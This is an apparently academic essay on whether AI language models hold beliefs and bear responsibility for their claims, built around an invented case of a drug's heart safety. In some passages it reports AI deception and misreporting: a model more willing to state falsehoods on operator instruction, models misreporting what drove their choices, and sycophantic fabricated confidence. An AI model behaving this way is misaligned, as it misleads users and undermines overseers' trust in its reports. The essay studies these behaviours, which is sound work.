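# Attributing beliefs to AI systems and holding them responsible for what they claim

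## What is asked when an AI system makes a claim

Large language models are computer programs that produce text, and companies use them to build chat assistants that answer factual questions. A doctor might ask such an assistant about a new drug and be told that the drug is safe for the heart. This reply has the form of a claim, a statement that a speaker puts forward as true. When a person makes a claim, hearers normally assume that the person believes it. If the claim turns out to be wrong, they may ask what it was based on and whether the person should have known better. Philosophers disagree about whether it makes sense to treat a language model in either of these ways.

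A belief is, roughly, a state of taking something to be true that shapes what its holder says, infers and does. Most parties could accept that description, but theories differ over what else a belief requires. Much of the disagreement about language models comes from this difference, though a good part comes from simpler questions about how the system got its information and what information it never received.

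### Where a language model gets its information

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of numerical weights that turns an input text into a prediction of what comes next. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) uses the example "To be or not to". The model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and "be" probably gets the highest. To write something longer, the program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the result. Information can enter this process through the weights, which training shaped, or through the input text, which engineers call the context.

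Training begins with pretraining, in which developers run the network over an enormous body of text, often trillions of words from websites, books, articles and computer code, and adjust the weights step by step to improve its predictions. Developers do not enter facts one at a time. If many documents state that a certain drug lowers blood pressure, training favours weights that make such sentences likely, because those weights predict the documents better. The result is a base model, which continues a text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions. It may respond to a question with another question, as Šekrst (2026) points out in *Who Put the I in AI?*, because questions often follow questions in ordinary text.

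Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers first train it further on selected dialogues in which an assistant answers a user well. Then people compare pairs of candidate answers, a second network learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and the developers adjust the model towards answers that the second network scores highly. Some laboratories base the comparisons on a written set of principles instead. Šekrst puts the dialogues at about 0.6 billion tokens, compared with 4 trillion in pretraining. Unlike text scraped from the web, every sentence in the dialogues is there because somebody decided to include it.

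*The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a post-trained model as adept at predicting what one particular character, the Assistant, might say. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, develop this idea in *The Persona Selection Model*. On their account, a network that has to predict novels, speeches and forum arguments learns to simulate many characters, and post-training then selects and refines one of them. They are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour this explains. The term "assistant persona" is useful even to someone who doubts the account, because it distinguishes the character from the network that produces its lines.

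The training text stops at some date, the knowledge cutoff. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of a single model, bears the date 1 September 2026 and gives a cutoff of June 2026, so a clinical trial that a journal published in August was already outside the training text when the card appeared. The company's help page, Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, warns users that models may know nothing of events after their cutoffs. Nor does a date before the cutoff guarantee that a document got in. Anthropic defines the "reliable" cutoff as the date through which a model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable, which is a good deal weaker than complete. Developers also filter what they collect. Anthropic's web crawler, according to the system card, stays out of pages that require a password or a sign-in, and plenty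 of medical journals sit behind exactly that kind of page. (Public and private datasets also go into the mix and may fill some of the gap.)

Everything else arrives through the context. It usually opens with a system prompt, which contains instructions from the operator (the business or person that deploys the assistant). The conversation follows. The operator's software may add documents from a database, and the assistant may have tools, such as web search, whose results are also added to the context. The context has a size limit, but it is now large. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, far more than ten trial reports need. The overview also mentions that an administrator can disable web search for an organisation, which makes requests that rely on it fail.

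A conversation ordinarily does not change a model's weights, so an assistant loses what it picked up from a document when the conversation ends, unless someone supplies the document again in the next one. While the document is in the conversation, the system can reread it line by line. By contrast, although a model can reproduce some passages of its training text word for word, it has no list of which documents were included or left out.

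### Four questions about one sentence

Take again the assistant's reply that the drug is safe for the heart. It is easy to run together several questions about it, and an answer to one of them tends to pass for an answer to the rest. In order, they are:

1. Does the system have a belief that the drug is safe for the heart?
2. Does the statement express that belief?
3. Is the belief the system's own?
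4. Is the system responsible for holding it?

Opinions on whether AI systems have beliefs at all range from the view that the idea is a category mistake to the view that coherent and apparently rational behaviour is enough. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the common argument that a language model only predicts tokens and therefore cannot do anything as sophisticated as reason or believe. They point out that the argument ignores post-training, which optimises the model for things other than prediction, and that it treats the objective that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does. The argument's failure leaves open whether language models have beliefs.

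Whether an AI system is conscious bears on whether it has beliefs only under some theories of belief. Millière and Buckner report an emerging consensus among philosophers and cognitive scientists that current language models are unlikely to be conscious. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes a family of views on which believing something means having a suitable set of dispositions. Some of these views count only dispositions to behave or to pass into other mental states, so a system could have beliefs without being conscious. Others include dispositions to have conscious experiences, and on those views a system without experience may not believe anything, however it behaves.

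A speaker can also state something without believing it. To assert something is to present oneself as believing it or having grounds for it, and not every utterance does that. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a pupil, Robin, who reads aloud from a worksheet that the side gate is closed and adds that she does not believe it. She does nothing wrong, because reading aloud requires only that she say what is printed. Philosophers dispute whether a language model asserts anything or only ever does something like reading aloud. The practical worry arises even while that dispute is unsettled. In its system card, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is more willing than other recent Claude models to obey an operator who tells it to state something "it knows to be false", provided that the falsehood seems fairly harmless to it. (Using the word "knows" assumes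 a good deal about the first question.) If a manufacturer's system prompt told an assistant to call the drug safe, the assistant might well do so whatever state the model was in.

Asking an assistant whether it believes what it said settles little, because the answer is one more statement from the same source. Šekrst traced the origin of models' statements about their own minds, using two families of small models with publicly released intermediate training stages. The stock denial of consciousness was almost absent from the pretraining text but common in the dialogues selected for later training. She concludes that a machine's report on itself is evidence for what it reports only if it is about that machine and depends on the state in question, and that no system she studied meets both conditions. Her models were far smaller than current commercial ones, so the finding may not carry over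 to them. It is still a reason not to treat a system's own word as decisive about whether it believes what it claims.

If an AI system's statement does express a belief, someone or something must hold that belief, and there are several candidates. Marks and colleagues distinguish the language model, the Assistant character and the AI assistant that a company deploys. They think it "fraught" to attribute beliefs to the model but sensible to attribute them to the character, much as a reader can discuss what the people in a story believe. The holder could also be a single conversation, or the deployed system together with its tools. The choice matters, for example, when a claim rests only on the documents in one conversation. The same model may be making the opposite claim in another conversation at the same moment, and it is then awkward to say that the model believes either. If a developer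 deliberately trained the belief in, one may also wonder whether it is the system's belief or the developer's.

The last question is whether the AI system is responsible for holding the belief. This differs from responsibility for making a statement, since a liar is responsible for a lie without believing it. The companies that train and deploy an assistant may also bear a great deal of responsibility, and the assistant's own standing doesn't excuse them.

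### Ownership and responsibility

The last two questions need definitions, because people who write on them do not share a vocabulary. Here, a belief is *minimally attributable* to a system when it is the system's own, so that others can credit the system with it and assess it as the system's belief, whether or not the system deserves blame. *Fuller epistemic responsibility* (epistemic means having to do with knowledge and evidence) also requires answerability and accountability. A system is answerable for a belief when others can properly demand its reasons and it is able to give them and to revise the belief. It is accountable when blame, lost trust or some sanction can be a proper response to its breaking a norm, such as the norm against ignoring evidence one already has.

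The contrast comes from the philosopher Gary Watson, who drew it for actions. Watson imagines a friend who gives up her ideals for a dull but secure job. Someone who calls the choice cowardly is criticizing her, since it came from her values. Yet she has broken no rule that others could hold her to, and in many such cases the choice is nobody else's business. Luvisotto's *Two Faces of Responsibility for Beliefs* extends the contrast to beliefs. In one of her examples, two people believe that a certain man is married, one because he wears a ring and the other because his shirt is neatly but not professionally ironed. The belief may be true, but the second person's reason shows something about how they see the world, and others may call them old-fashioned for it. Luvisotto argues that most writers on belief have neglected this kind of assessment and considered only accountability, which involves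 norms, blame and a requirement that the believer have some control over the belief. She suggests that the reactions that go with accountability in matters of knowledge largely concern how much we continue to trust the person.

Her notion of attributability is more demanding than the minimal one. In her view, people are responsible in this sense for whatever manifests their "evaluative orientation", roughly their values and the way these make them sensitive to reasons. She allows that some beliefs, such as that it is raining or that Napoleon was French, may not manifest this orientation. A belief about what a drug does to the heart seems at first to be similar, but minimal attributability does not exclude it for that reason.

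Others draw these distinctions differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, attributionists hold that if an action or attitude is attributable to someone in the relevant sense, that is enough to hold the person accountable for it. David Shoemaker recognises three kinds of responsibility and makes answerability the one that responds to a person's evaluative judgments. Angela Smith and Pamela Hieronymi use "answerability" for something close to the attributionist view, while Derk Pereboom uses it for a form of responsibility that sceptics about responsibility could accept. Boult, in *Knowledge and Attributability*, also counts at least three notions of responsibility that bear on belief and treats attributability as a weaker one. Some of these differences are only about words, but the attributionists' disagreement is substantive. Anyone who sides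 with them will require much less, once a belief is attributable to someone, before holding that person accountable for it.

### The drug case

In an invented case, ten trials of similar size and quality have tested a drug. Seven found that it damages the heart and three did not, and the three do not cancel out the seven. A doctor asks an AI assistant about the drug, and the assistant says that it is safe for the heart. The seven reports are counterevidence, which is evidence against the belief or the grounds for it. The variants of this case differ only in where the counterevidence was, and the assistant gives the same reply in each.

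| Variant | Trials in the training text | Reports in the context | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unspecified | all ten | unspecified |
| 2 | the three favourable ones | none | unspecified |
| 3 | none | the three favourable ones | disabled |
| 4 | none | the three favourable ones | available, but the assistant does not use it |

In variant 1, the assistant is given all ten reports but ignores seven of them. The reason is unclear. The seven may have come late in a long set of documents, or the system prompt may have praised the drug.

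Variant 2 moves the gap into the training data, which makes it a training limit. The weights carry traces of three trials but not of the seven that provide counterevidence, and the conversation adds no report of any trial. The seven reports could have been left out unintentionally, if they were behind a sign-in page, or someone could have removed them. Nothing in the conversation would show which had happened.

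In variants 3 and 4, the model learned about none of the ten trials in training, perhaps because they all appeared after its cutoff. The operator supplies three reports and either withholds the other seven or never had them, though all seven are on the public web. In variant 3, an administrator has disabled search, so the assistant has no way to get the seven reports, and the gap is a context limit. In variant 4, search is on and a single query would find them, but the assistant answers the doctor without searching.

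## What it takes to have a belief, and whether language models do

The assistant produces the same sentence in every variant of the drug case, but a printed leaflet could carry that sentence too, and nobody thinks the leaflet believes it. Theories of belief differ on what more the assistant would need. They divide roughly into those that focus on what is inside the believer and those that focus on what the believer does. The two kinds of evidence usually agree for people, so the difference seldom matters, but they may not agree for language models.

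### Inner states or patterns of behaviour

Representationalism, a view that Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske defended, holds that to believe a drug is safe is to have an inner state that represents the drug as safe and plays the right causal role among one's other states. For instance, the state might combine with a wish to spare the patient harm and so lead to a prescription. A state represents in this sense if it has truth conditions, meaning that it is correct if the world is one way and incorrect if the world is another. For a representationalist, sensible conversation is only indirect evidence that a language model has beliefs, so someone also has to find out what happens in the network between the question and the answer.

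The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel takes the opposite view in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*. He thinks a belief is a pattern of dispositions, and the underlying machinery doesn't matter as long as it supports the pattern. In his example, believing that plaid dungarees are hideous means being disposed to say so if asked, to refuse to wear them, to feel revolted at the sight of them and to think less of a friend's taste for buying a pair. He compares this with being an extravert, which is also a matter of how someone tends to act and react, regardless of what their neurons are doing.

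Schwitzgebel's argument is partly about what the word "belief" is for. Suppose two friends have exactly the same dispositions but quite different inner architectures, and we say that only one of them has beliefs. We would soon want a word for what the two have in common, and that word would be more useful than "belief". Some philosophers object that a scientific account should describe the architecture that produces the dispositions. Schwitzgebel replies that this would yield a science of human or mammalian belief, and that ruling out AI systems merely because their architecture differs would end the inquiry too early.

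The dispositions on his list include feelings, so an entity with no conscious experience could be at best an in-between case of a believer. As nobody can yet settle which AI systems are conscious, he introduces a second concept, *belief\**, which drops the experiential part and keeps the rest. He gives five conditions for a language model to have a belief\*. Applied to the claim that the drug is safe for the heart, they are as follows:

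- When someone asks directly, the assistant consistently says that the drug is safe for the heart, or something to that effect.
- It often says so when the point is relevant to something else, such as advice for a patient with a weak heart.
- It rarely denies the claim or professes ignorance about it, and rarely denies what plainly follows from it.
- If the claim and its other beliefs\* plainly imply something that matters to its answer, it commonly draws that conclusion.
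- All this stays fairly stable unless new evidence against the claim appears.

Schwitzgebel judged in early 2025 that language models did not generally meet these conditions. He had asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, then counted along the row in the same reply and arrived at cobalt. But he thought the models of the time were stable enough for belief\* about common knowledge, such as that Paris is the capital of France. Those models are now out of date, and he expected the verdict to shift as systems improved. He also recommends a practical standard, which requires only that the pattern be good enough for the purpose at hand. That standard would presumably be stricter for a doctor's purposes than for a pub quiz.

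Interpretivism, which Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett made prominent, is another view on which having beliefs does not depend on particular internal workings. It holds that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them is the best explanation of sufficiently complex behaviour. Beliefs and desires have to be attributed together. According to Robert Stalnaker, someone who believes a thing has a disposition to do what would generally get them what they want if this belief and their other beliefs were true. An interpretivist who attributes beliefs to a language model must therefore also find something like goals in it, which is not among the conditions for belief\*.

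David Chalmers offers a way of talking that avoids taking sides. In his terminology a system has a *quasi-belief* that the drug is safe if an interpreter could make sense of its behaviour by taking it to believe that the drug is safe. Whether it really believes this remains open. Current assistants qualify for a great many quasi-beliefs, and even a sceptic can agree, because the term commits its user to so little. It would be a mistake to start from a quasi-belief and then slip into treating the system as a believer in the full sense. (Chalmers attributes quasi-beliefs mainly to single threads of conversation, so the term also raises the question of what the believer is.)

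### From Shanahan's warning to agents

In 2022 the computer scientist Murray Shanahan warned against using words like "knows" and "believes" loosely of language models. His reason, which Herrmann and Levinstein quote in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), was that "a bare-bones LLM" fundamentally only predicts sequences. Millière and Buckner call this reasoning the redescription fallacy. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, yet humans track the truth about some things because doing so helped. A network that has to predict a physics textbook might likewise do better by keeping track of some physics. Herrmann and Levinstein had already argued in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question.

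Much of what Shanahan described has also changed. Few people now use a bare-bones model; most use assistants that have gone through post-training and can often search the web, read images and run programs. Researchers have also learned a lot about what happens inside the networks. His warning against taking fluent text as sufficient evidence of belief still applies, but it can no longer rest on the claim that prediction alone produces the text.

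In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein consider how much the newer evidence shows. They observe that nearly every theory explains belief by some combination of internal representations and dispositions to act. They argue that language models have robust representations of the world, but that it is an open question whether they have robust dispositions to act, and therefore whether they have beliefs.

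To support the claim about representations, they collect conditions from rival theories and argue that language models meet all of them. One condition is that internal states carry information about the world. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a network that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without any description of the rules or the board. Li's team then trained a separate program, called a *probe*, to guess from the network's internal activity alone whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time.

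A probe might have recovered the list of moves from the network's activity and computed the board itself, even if the network did not represent the board. A second condition therefore requires the states to cause behaviour. The experimenters altered the activity to change the state of a square, and the network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. The network had also not just memorised games. Li and colleagues left one of the four possible opening moves out of the training data, and the network did equally well on games that began with that move.

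Structural theories require the relations between representations to mirror relations in the world. Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3, a text-only model, small grids with examples of only northerly and easterly positions, and it could then correctly label positions to the south and west. Theories that tie meaning to biological function require representations to arise through something like natural selection. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training qualifies because it keeps the weights that reduce prediction error. They don't think it matters that training adjusts the weights in a chosen direction while mutation is random.

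The remaining condition, that the representations take part in a recognisable kind of reasoning, seems the least secure. Goldstein and Levinstein mention evidence that Othello-GPT picks its moves partly with thousands of one-off rules, and that models which have learned that A is B can fail to answer questions about B. But researchers at Anthropic who traced the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku found that it combined separately stored facts to reach an answer, and used the same internal features for the same concept in English, French and Chinese. This is better evidence than Othello-GPT for a case like the drug one, because it comes from a commercial model handling ordinary facts.

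Whether language models can act is a harder question, because a system that only produces text might seem unable to. Goldstein and Levinstein, however, see no reason why a person whose whole life took place in text could not have beliefs and desires. Language models also now work as agents. A coding agent splits a task into parts, writes and tests code across many files, and tries something else when a plan fails. An interpretivist, at least, would naturally describe it as believing certain things about the code and wanting the tests to pass.

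They list several complications. An agent gets its goals from a user's instructions, it starts each session afresh unless someone supplies notes from earlier ones, and its training may have left it with competing tendencies instead of a coherent set of desires. The point about instructions seems weak as an objection to attributing beliefs to the agent, because an employee who carries out someone else's plan still has beliefs about how it is going.

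Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability as potentially the most serious threat. A small change in the wording of a question can change a model's behaviour a good deal, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing any one goal. One possible answer is that each conversation involves a different agent whose goals are stable enough within that conversation. An agent playing chess in one conversation need not care about the poetry that another agent is writing elsewhere. Alternatively, the model may have a stable underlying goal, such as pleasing the user, and its varying statements may be lies. On this second answer, the model can still have beliefs, but what it says is poor evidence of them. Representationalists face a similar problem, because an internal state that guides behaviour under one wording but not another hardly plays the role of a belief. Goldstein and Levinstein still think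 the question is easier to settle for representationalists, because researchers can inspect a network far more closely than a brain.

The philosopher Grace Helton argues that a state is a belief only if its holder ought to revise it in the face of strong counterevidence, and that nobody ought to do what they are unable to do. A model's weights stay fixed once training ends, so it may seem unable to revise anything. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that models do adjust to new information within a conversation. They distinguish dispositional representations, which the weights store, from occurrent ones, which appear in the network's activity as it processes a text. Even if Helton is right, a model could have occurrent beliefs, alongside stored representations that guide what it says but don't count as beliefs.

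### Reading beliefs off a network's activity

An economist can offer bets or pay for accurate forecasts to learn what someone believes. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that neither method works well on a language model, which cannot receive the money and may not care about it. But researchers can record every number the network computes, so Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking for an internal representation of truth. By this they mean a mechanism that marks a sentence as true or false, where the network uses that mark to compute its output.

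Researchers usually use a probe to test whether a model treats a sentence as true. As the network processes the sentence, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. The probe classifies the sentence as true or false using only one of these lists, much as a scientist might try to tell from a brain scan whether someone believes what they are reading. The simplest kind of probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. If each sentence is pictured as a point in a space of thousands of dimensions, the probe has found a direction that separates the true sentences from the false ones, which researchers call a truth direction.

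*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Bürger and colleagues fed a model true and false statements, collected activations from its intermediate layers and trained a linear probe on them. The probe separated true statements from false ones well in the early to middle layers and less well in later ones. *Understanding Large Language Models* concludes that a model sometimes determines the right answer during processing but still gives a wrong one. This may be so, but the probe shows only that the activations carry information that correlates with truth in that set of statements, and other properties may correlate with truth in the same set.

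Levinstein and Herrmann demonstrated the problem in *Still No Lie Detector*. Azaria and Mitchell had trained probes that did very well on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", but their data contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences like "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, depending on the layer and the training method. Guessing would score about 50% on an evenly balanced set. Training the probes on some other negated sentences did not solve the problem. The probes had not found a representation of truth in the activations, because negating a sentence reverses its truth value and should have reversed the probes' output.

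They also tested a method by Burns and colleagues that needs no labels. It looks for a quantity in the activations that behaves like a probability, in that its values for a statement and for the statement's negation add up to one. This method failed too, and Levinstein and Herrmann think it failed because too many things other than belief meet that condition. If most Westerners believe a statement, they mostly disbelieve its negation, so a probe that detects whether most Westerners believe a statement would pass the test nearly as well as one that detects whether the statement is true.

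Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* to address these failures. They treat each as a matter of degree and do not think accuracy or coherence alone is enough.

*Accuracy* requires the decoded beliefs to be mostly true on questions the model ought to get right, such as whether Paris is in France, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs so well. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only reasonable beliefs. They note that whoever controls a model's training data and prompts could trick it into "having terrible beliefs", like the demon that Descartes imagined deceiving him about everything. They chose accuracy because it is much easier to test. The test can use only settled facts, so they exclude sentences such as "most people won't benefit from taking multi-vitamins". It would also have to exclude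 a claim about a new drug with conflicting trial results.

*Coherence* requires the decoded beliefs to fit together. If the probe finds strong belief in "Paris is in France", it should find strong disbelief in "Paris is not in France". It should also give the same reading for "Paris is in France and Proust was French" as for "Proust was French and Paris is in France". Coherence can be tested without knowing which sentences are true. For example, a coherent believer is certain that the number of stars in the Milky Way is either odd or even, although nobody knows which.

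*Uniformity* requires the same method of decoding to work across subjects. A truth direction that works for the sizes of numbers but not for the locations of cities fails this criterion. Uniformity would let a researcher train a probe on settled facts and then apply it where the facts are in dispute. Herrmann and Levinstein cite some weak evidence against it from Marks and Tegmark, who found that the direction could differ even between positively and negatively phrased statements about cities. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) measures uniformity by comparing the angles between truth directions from different tasks, and by applying a probe from one task to another and scoring how well it ranks true statements above false ones.

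*Use* requires the model to rely on the representation. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple on a walk in the rain. After it recommends the umbrella, the researcher shifts the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards the false end of the truth direction. If the model now recommends the newspaper, the representation was functioning as a belief. If the advice stays the same, the probe may have found something the model does not use. Such tests are harder than for Othello, because a belief's effects depend on the believer's aims, and a system that wanted to deceive would also benefit from true beliefs.

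### How language models have fared

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested language models against all four criteria. They trained linear probes on two kinds of activity: the list of numbers that passes from layer to layer, and the output of single attention heads, small components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Large models did well on accuracy. Steering the activations along the directions the probes found reliably changed the models' later behaviour, which is evidence that they meet the use criterion. Coherence was only moderate, even with calibrated probes and with probes moved from one dataset to another. On uniformity, a probe trained on varied data found a truth direction that was consistent across subjects. The results were particularly encouraging for single heads.

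This improves considerably on the probes of 2023. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that, under some standard theories, language models can have beliefs. One such theory is minimal functionalism, a relatively undemanding view that defines belief by the role it plays. The moderate result on coherence leaves more room for doubt than the others. A system that marks "the drug is safe for the heart" as true but does not clearly mark "the drug damages the heart" as false lacks something we expect of a believer.

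Superficialism suggests a different test, which looks for patterns in a model's choices without examining the network's internals. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) gave models pairs of options on three themes (drugs, policies and software). Each option was better than the other in at least one respect. The drugs, for example, were rated low, medium or high for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and the model had to pick the one that would do more for patients over five years. Each theme had 400 pairs for finding the pattern and 100 for testing it. Freedman and Toni presented every pair in four versions, which differed in the order of presentation, and gave each version to the model three times. The models were GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each with and without extended reasoning.

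They then fitted a simple equation to each model's choices:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄

Here p is the probability of choosing option A, each d is A's lead over B on one attribute (between −2 and 2), and each β measures how strongly that attribute affects the choices. According to the equation, the attribute whose product βd most favors the predicted option drove the choice. Freedman and Toni compared this attribute with the one the model itself named as most important.

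The equation predicted choices on new pairs correctly 80.4% of the time, well ahead of simple rules such as counting how many attributes favoured each option. The attribute it identified as decisive matched the one the model named in only 61.0% of cases, and in 57.4% for drugs. Some mismatches were close calls between two attributes, but not all. In 314 cases of disagreement, the experimenters tried deleting each attribute from the prompt. Deleting the one the equation identified changed the choice 59.2% of the time, against 36.0% for the one the model named. The models' stated reasons therefore reflected only part of the structure of their choices. When Freedman and Toni replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the thickness of the border on the drug's label, the models named that attribute as decisive in fewer than 1% of cases.

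Freedman and Toni claim only a weak form of superficial belief for these models, confined to the kind of decision they studied. That seems right, because priorities among attributes are closer to preferences than to beliefs about a particular drug, the models were small, and two answers to the same problem in different versions or samples agreed only 73% of the time. However, the drug theme shows how a system could weigh safety systematically and still misreport what influenced its choice.

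Repeating a question is a poor test of whether a model has a stable belief. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) reports that even when models answered a factual question with perfect consistency, their accuracy could fall sharply under mild interference from the context. Their answers were more stable when they also answered related questions coherently. This fits Schwitzgebel's conditions, most of which concern a claim's connections with other claims.

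### Whether the measurements track anything

*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) examines the practice of assigning *credences*, or degrees of confidence, to language models. Researchers commonly do this in three ways. They may ask the model how confident it is that David Fincher directed *Fight Club* and accept its answer, such as "75%", as its credence. They may ask who directed the film a hundred times and count how often the answer is Fincher. Or they may ask whether the statement is true or false and look up the probability that the network assigns to the token "True". The three methods may give different figures.

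Keeling and Street argue that scientists mean it literally when they attribute credences, or degrees of confidence, to language models. Developers who say they want honest models want a model's stated confidence to match its real confidence, and they know that a model could give well-calibrated figures just by imitating a well-calibrated person. Keeling and Street think it plausible that language models have credences, though the evidence is inconclusive. They also argue that, even if the credences exist, the standard techniques for measuring them may fail to track them, so most published attributions could be false. A model's reported confidence, for example, could reflect imitation rather than its own credence. Another measure is the probability a model assigns to the word "True", but this is in the first place a probability about which word comes next.

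People who think of belief as a pattern of behaviour have one reply to Keeling and Street's doubt. Keeling and Street themselves note that economists often treat credences as constructs derived from choices, with no claim about inner states. If that is all a credence is, a measure that predicts what the model will say and do across many situations tracks its credence, and there is no further hidden quantity to measure. However, the measure would have to predict much more than the answer to one repeated question. Representationalists need another reply and can look to experiments that intervene on the network. Mendozza and Søgaard's steering suggests that some internal states affect the model in the way that taking something to be true should. It would still need to be shown that the strength of such a state corresponds to a degree of confidence, so Keeling and Street's doubt still largely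 applies to precise figures.

Friedman and Duede raise the opposite worry in *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, that looking inside a system is no substitute for watching its behaviour. They ask what features a representation must have to be a belief, and their list includes both the information it carries and its connection to action. A researcher who finds a direction in a model's activations still needs a reason to call it a belief that a drug is safe rather than a record of how often people have called the drug safe. It is hard to see what that reason could be unless the state makes the system act as a believer would.

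Herrmann and Levinstein can accept much of this, since their criterion of use already ties the representation to what the model does. The disagreement is over how much weight to give behavioural evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein looked inside the network partly because, when they wrote, they thought that language models did no long-term planning and had few ways to affect the world. Coding agents have weakened that reason. Because there is now more behaviour to observe, Friedman and Duede's demand is easier to meet, and there is less excuse for ignoring it. Internal evidence is still useful when behaviour is ambiguous, such as when an assistant might be repeating what its operator told it to say.

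### Which theories make the assistant a believer

A quasi-belief is the easiest state to attribute to the assistant in the drug case. In all four variants, the doctor can make sense of the reply by interpreting the assistant as believing that the drug is safe for the heart, as long as nothing else in the conversation conflicts with this reading. An interpretivist who accepts that the assistant has a goal, such as giving the doctor useful advice, can go further and call it a belief.

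Belief\* requires more than one reply, and the variants differ once the assistant gives further replies. In variant 1 the assistant has all ten reports in front of it. If the doctor asks what each trial found, the assistant might correctly list seven that found heart damage but go on calling the drug safe. It would then be affirming things that plainly count against its own claim, and it would look less like a believer than like Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the iron and cobalt case. If it instead left the seven reports out of every answer, its answers would be more consistent and the case for belief\* would be stronger, even though it would be handling the evidence no better.

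In variant 2 the claim comes from the weights, so the assistant might make it in thousands of separate conversations, which would be good evidence of a stable disposition. But three trial reports are a tiny part of the training text, and a model may be inconsistent about such obscure facts. In variants 3 and 4 the disposition depends on the three favourable reports in the context and ends with the conversation, though the assistant may be perfectly consistent until then. If the doctor then pasted in the seven missing reports and the assistant changed its answer, the change would not count against its having had the belief\*, because the stability condition makes an exception for new evidence. The change would also meet Helton's requirement that a believer be able to revise its beliefs.

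None of these theories requires the believer to have seen all the evidence. A person deceived by Descartes's demon still has beliefs, and an assistant might too, even if its training text or context contained only the three favourable trials.

A representationalist could conclude little from the reply itself and would have to examine the network. Because the claim about the drug is false on the balance of the trials but belongs to a disputed field, a researcher would have to train a probe on settled facts and assume that the network represents truth the same way for both kinds of claim. A probe with only two outputs would also return "true" or "false" even if the network had no view. A more telling experiment would push the relevant activation towards falsity and test whether the assistant began to warn patients with weak hearts. Even a clear result would not establish full belief on Schwitzgebel's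 own theory, which treats an assistant without conscious experience as an in-between case at most.

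## When a statement expresses a belief, and which entity holds it

Even if the assistant believes the drug is safe, the sentence on the doctor's screen may not come from that belief. An operator might have told the assistant to play a sales representative, or the doctor might have asked what the manufacturer says about the drug or requested a first draft of a leaflet. In each case the assistant can write "the drug is safe for the heart" without presenting this as its own view, and nobody is misled as long as every reader knows that. A liar, by contrast, presents a claim as their own view while believing it is false. Someone who only wants to please may present a claim as their own view without having formed one.

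Developers' rules recognise some of these differences. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its models. The document, which Anthropic uses in training, sets what the company calls high standards of honesty. But Anthropic also uses the term "performative assertions", which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, applies to playing devil's advocate or another character. Exempting such assertions from the honesty standards makes sense only if both sides know about the performance. If the operator assigns the sales role in a system prompt that the doctor cannot see, the doctor receives a performance that looks like a sincere answer.

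Language models can tell assertion from performance in other people's speech, at least in simple cases. Zheng and colleagues used a puzzle from the philosopher G. E. Moore, who noticed that nobody can sensibly assert "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", though both halves could be true. They built 200 sentences of this form and asked 12 models whether the speaker made sense. With reasoning switched on, the models accepted the sentence 53 percentage points more often when the speaker was reading its first half from a worksheet than when she was asserting it. For an ordinary coherent sentence, the difference was 6 points. However, the models seem to have applied a rule they had already learned, since Claude Haiku 5.5 and the Qwen models mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their reasoning traces. When the models chose what they would say in a given situation, they asserted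 only what the speaker believed, but as listeners they did not expect other speakers to do the same. A system could have this knowledge about assertion without ever asserting anything.

A tendency to please is harder to separate from sincerity, because training can reward it. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) reports that a commercial model gave the current time in Tokyo as 3:47 PM, then apologised when the user pointed out that it had no access to the time. DeVilling compares such answers to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, speech produced without concern for whether it is true. People who rate answers prefer confident ones, so the model learns to sound confident. Truth still affects the reward, though DeVilling concludes otherwise. Raters notice many false answers and mark them down, and the makers of some models, including OLMo 2, add a training stage that uses answers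 a program can verify. But a rater who knows no cardiology cannot check a sentence about what a drug does to the heart. On Frankfurt's account, a bullshitter, unlike a liar, needs no view about the truth, so if DeVilling is right about a particular answer, that answer expresses no belief.

### Whether a language model can assert anything

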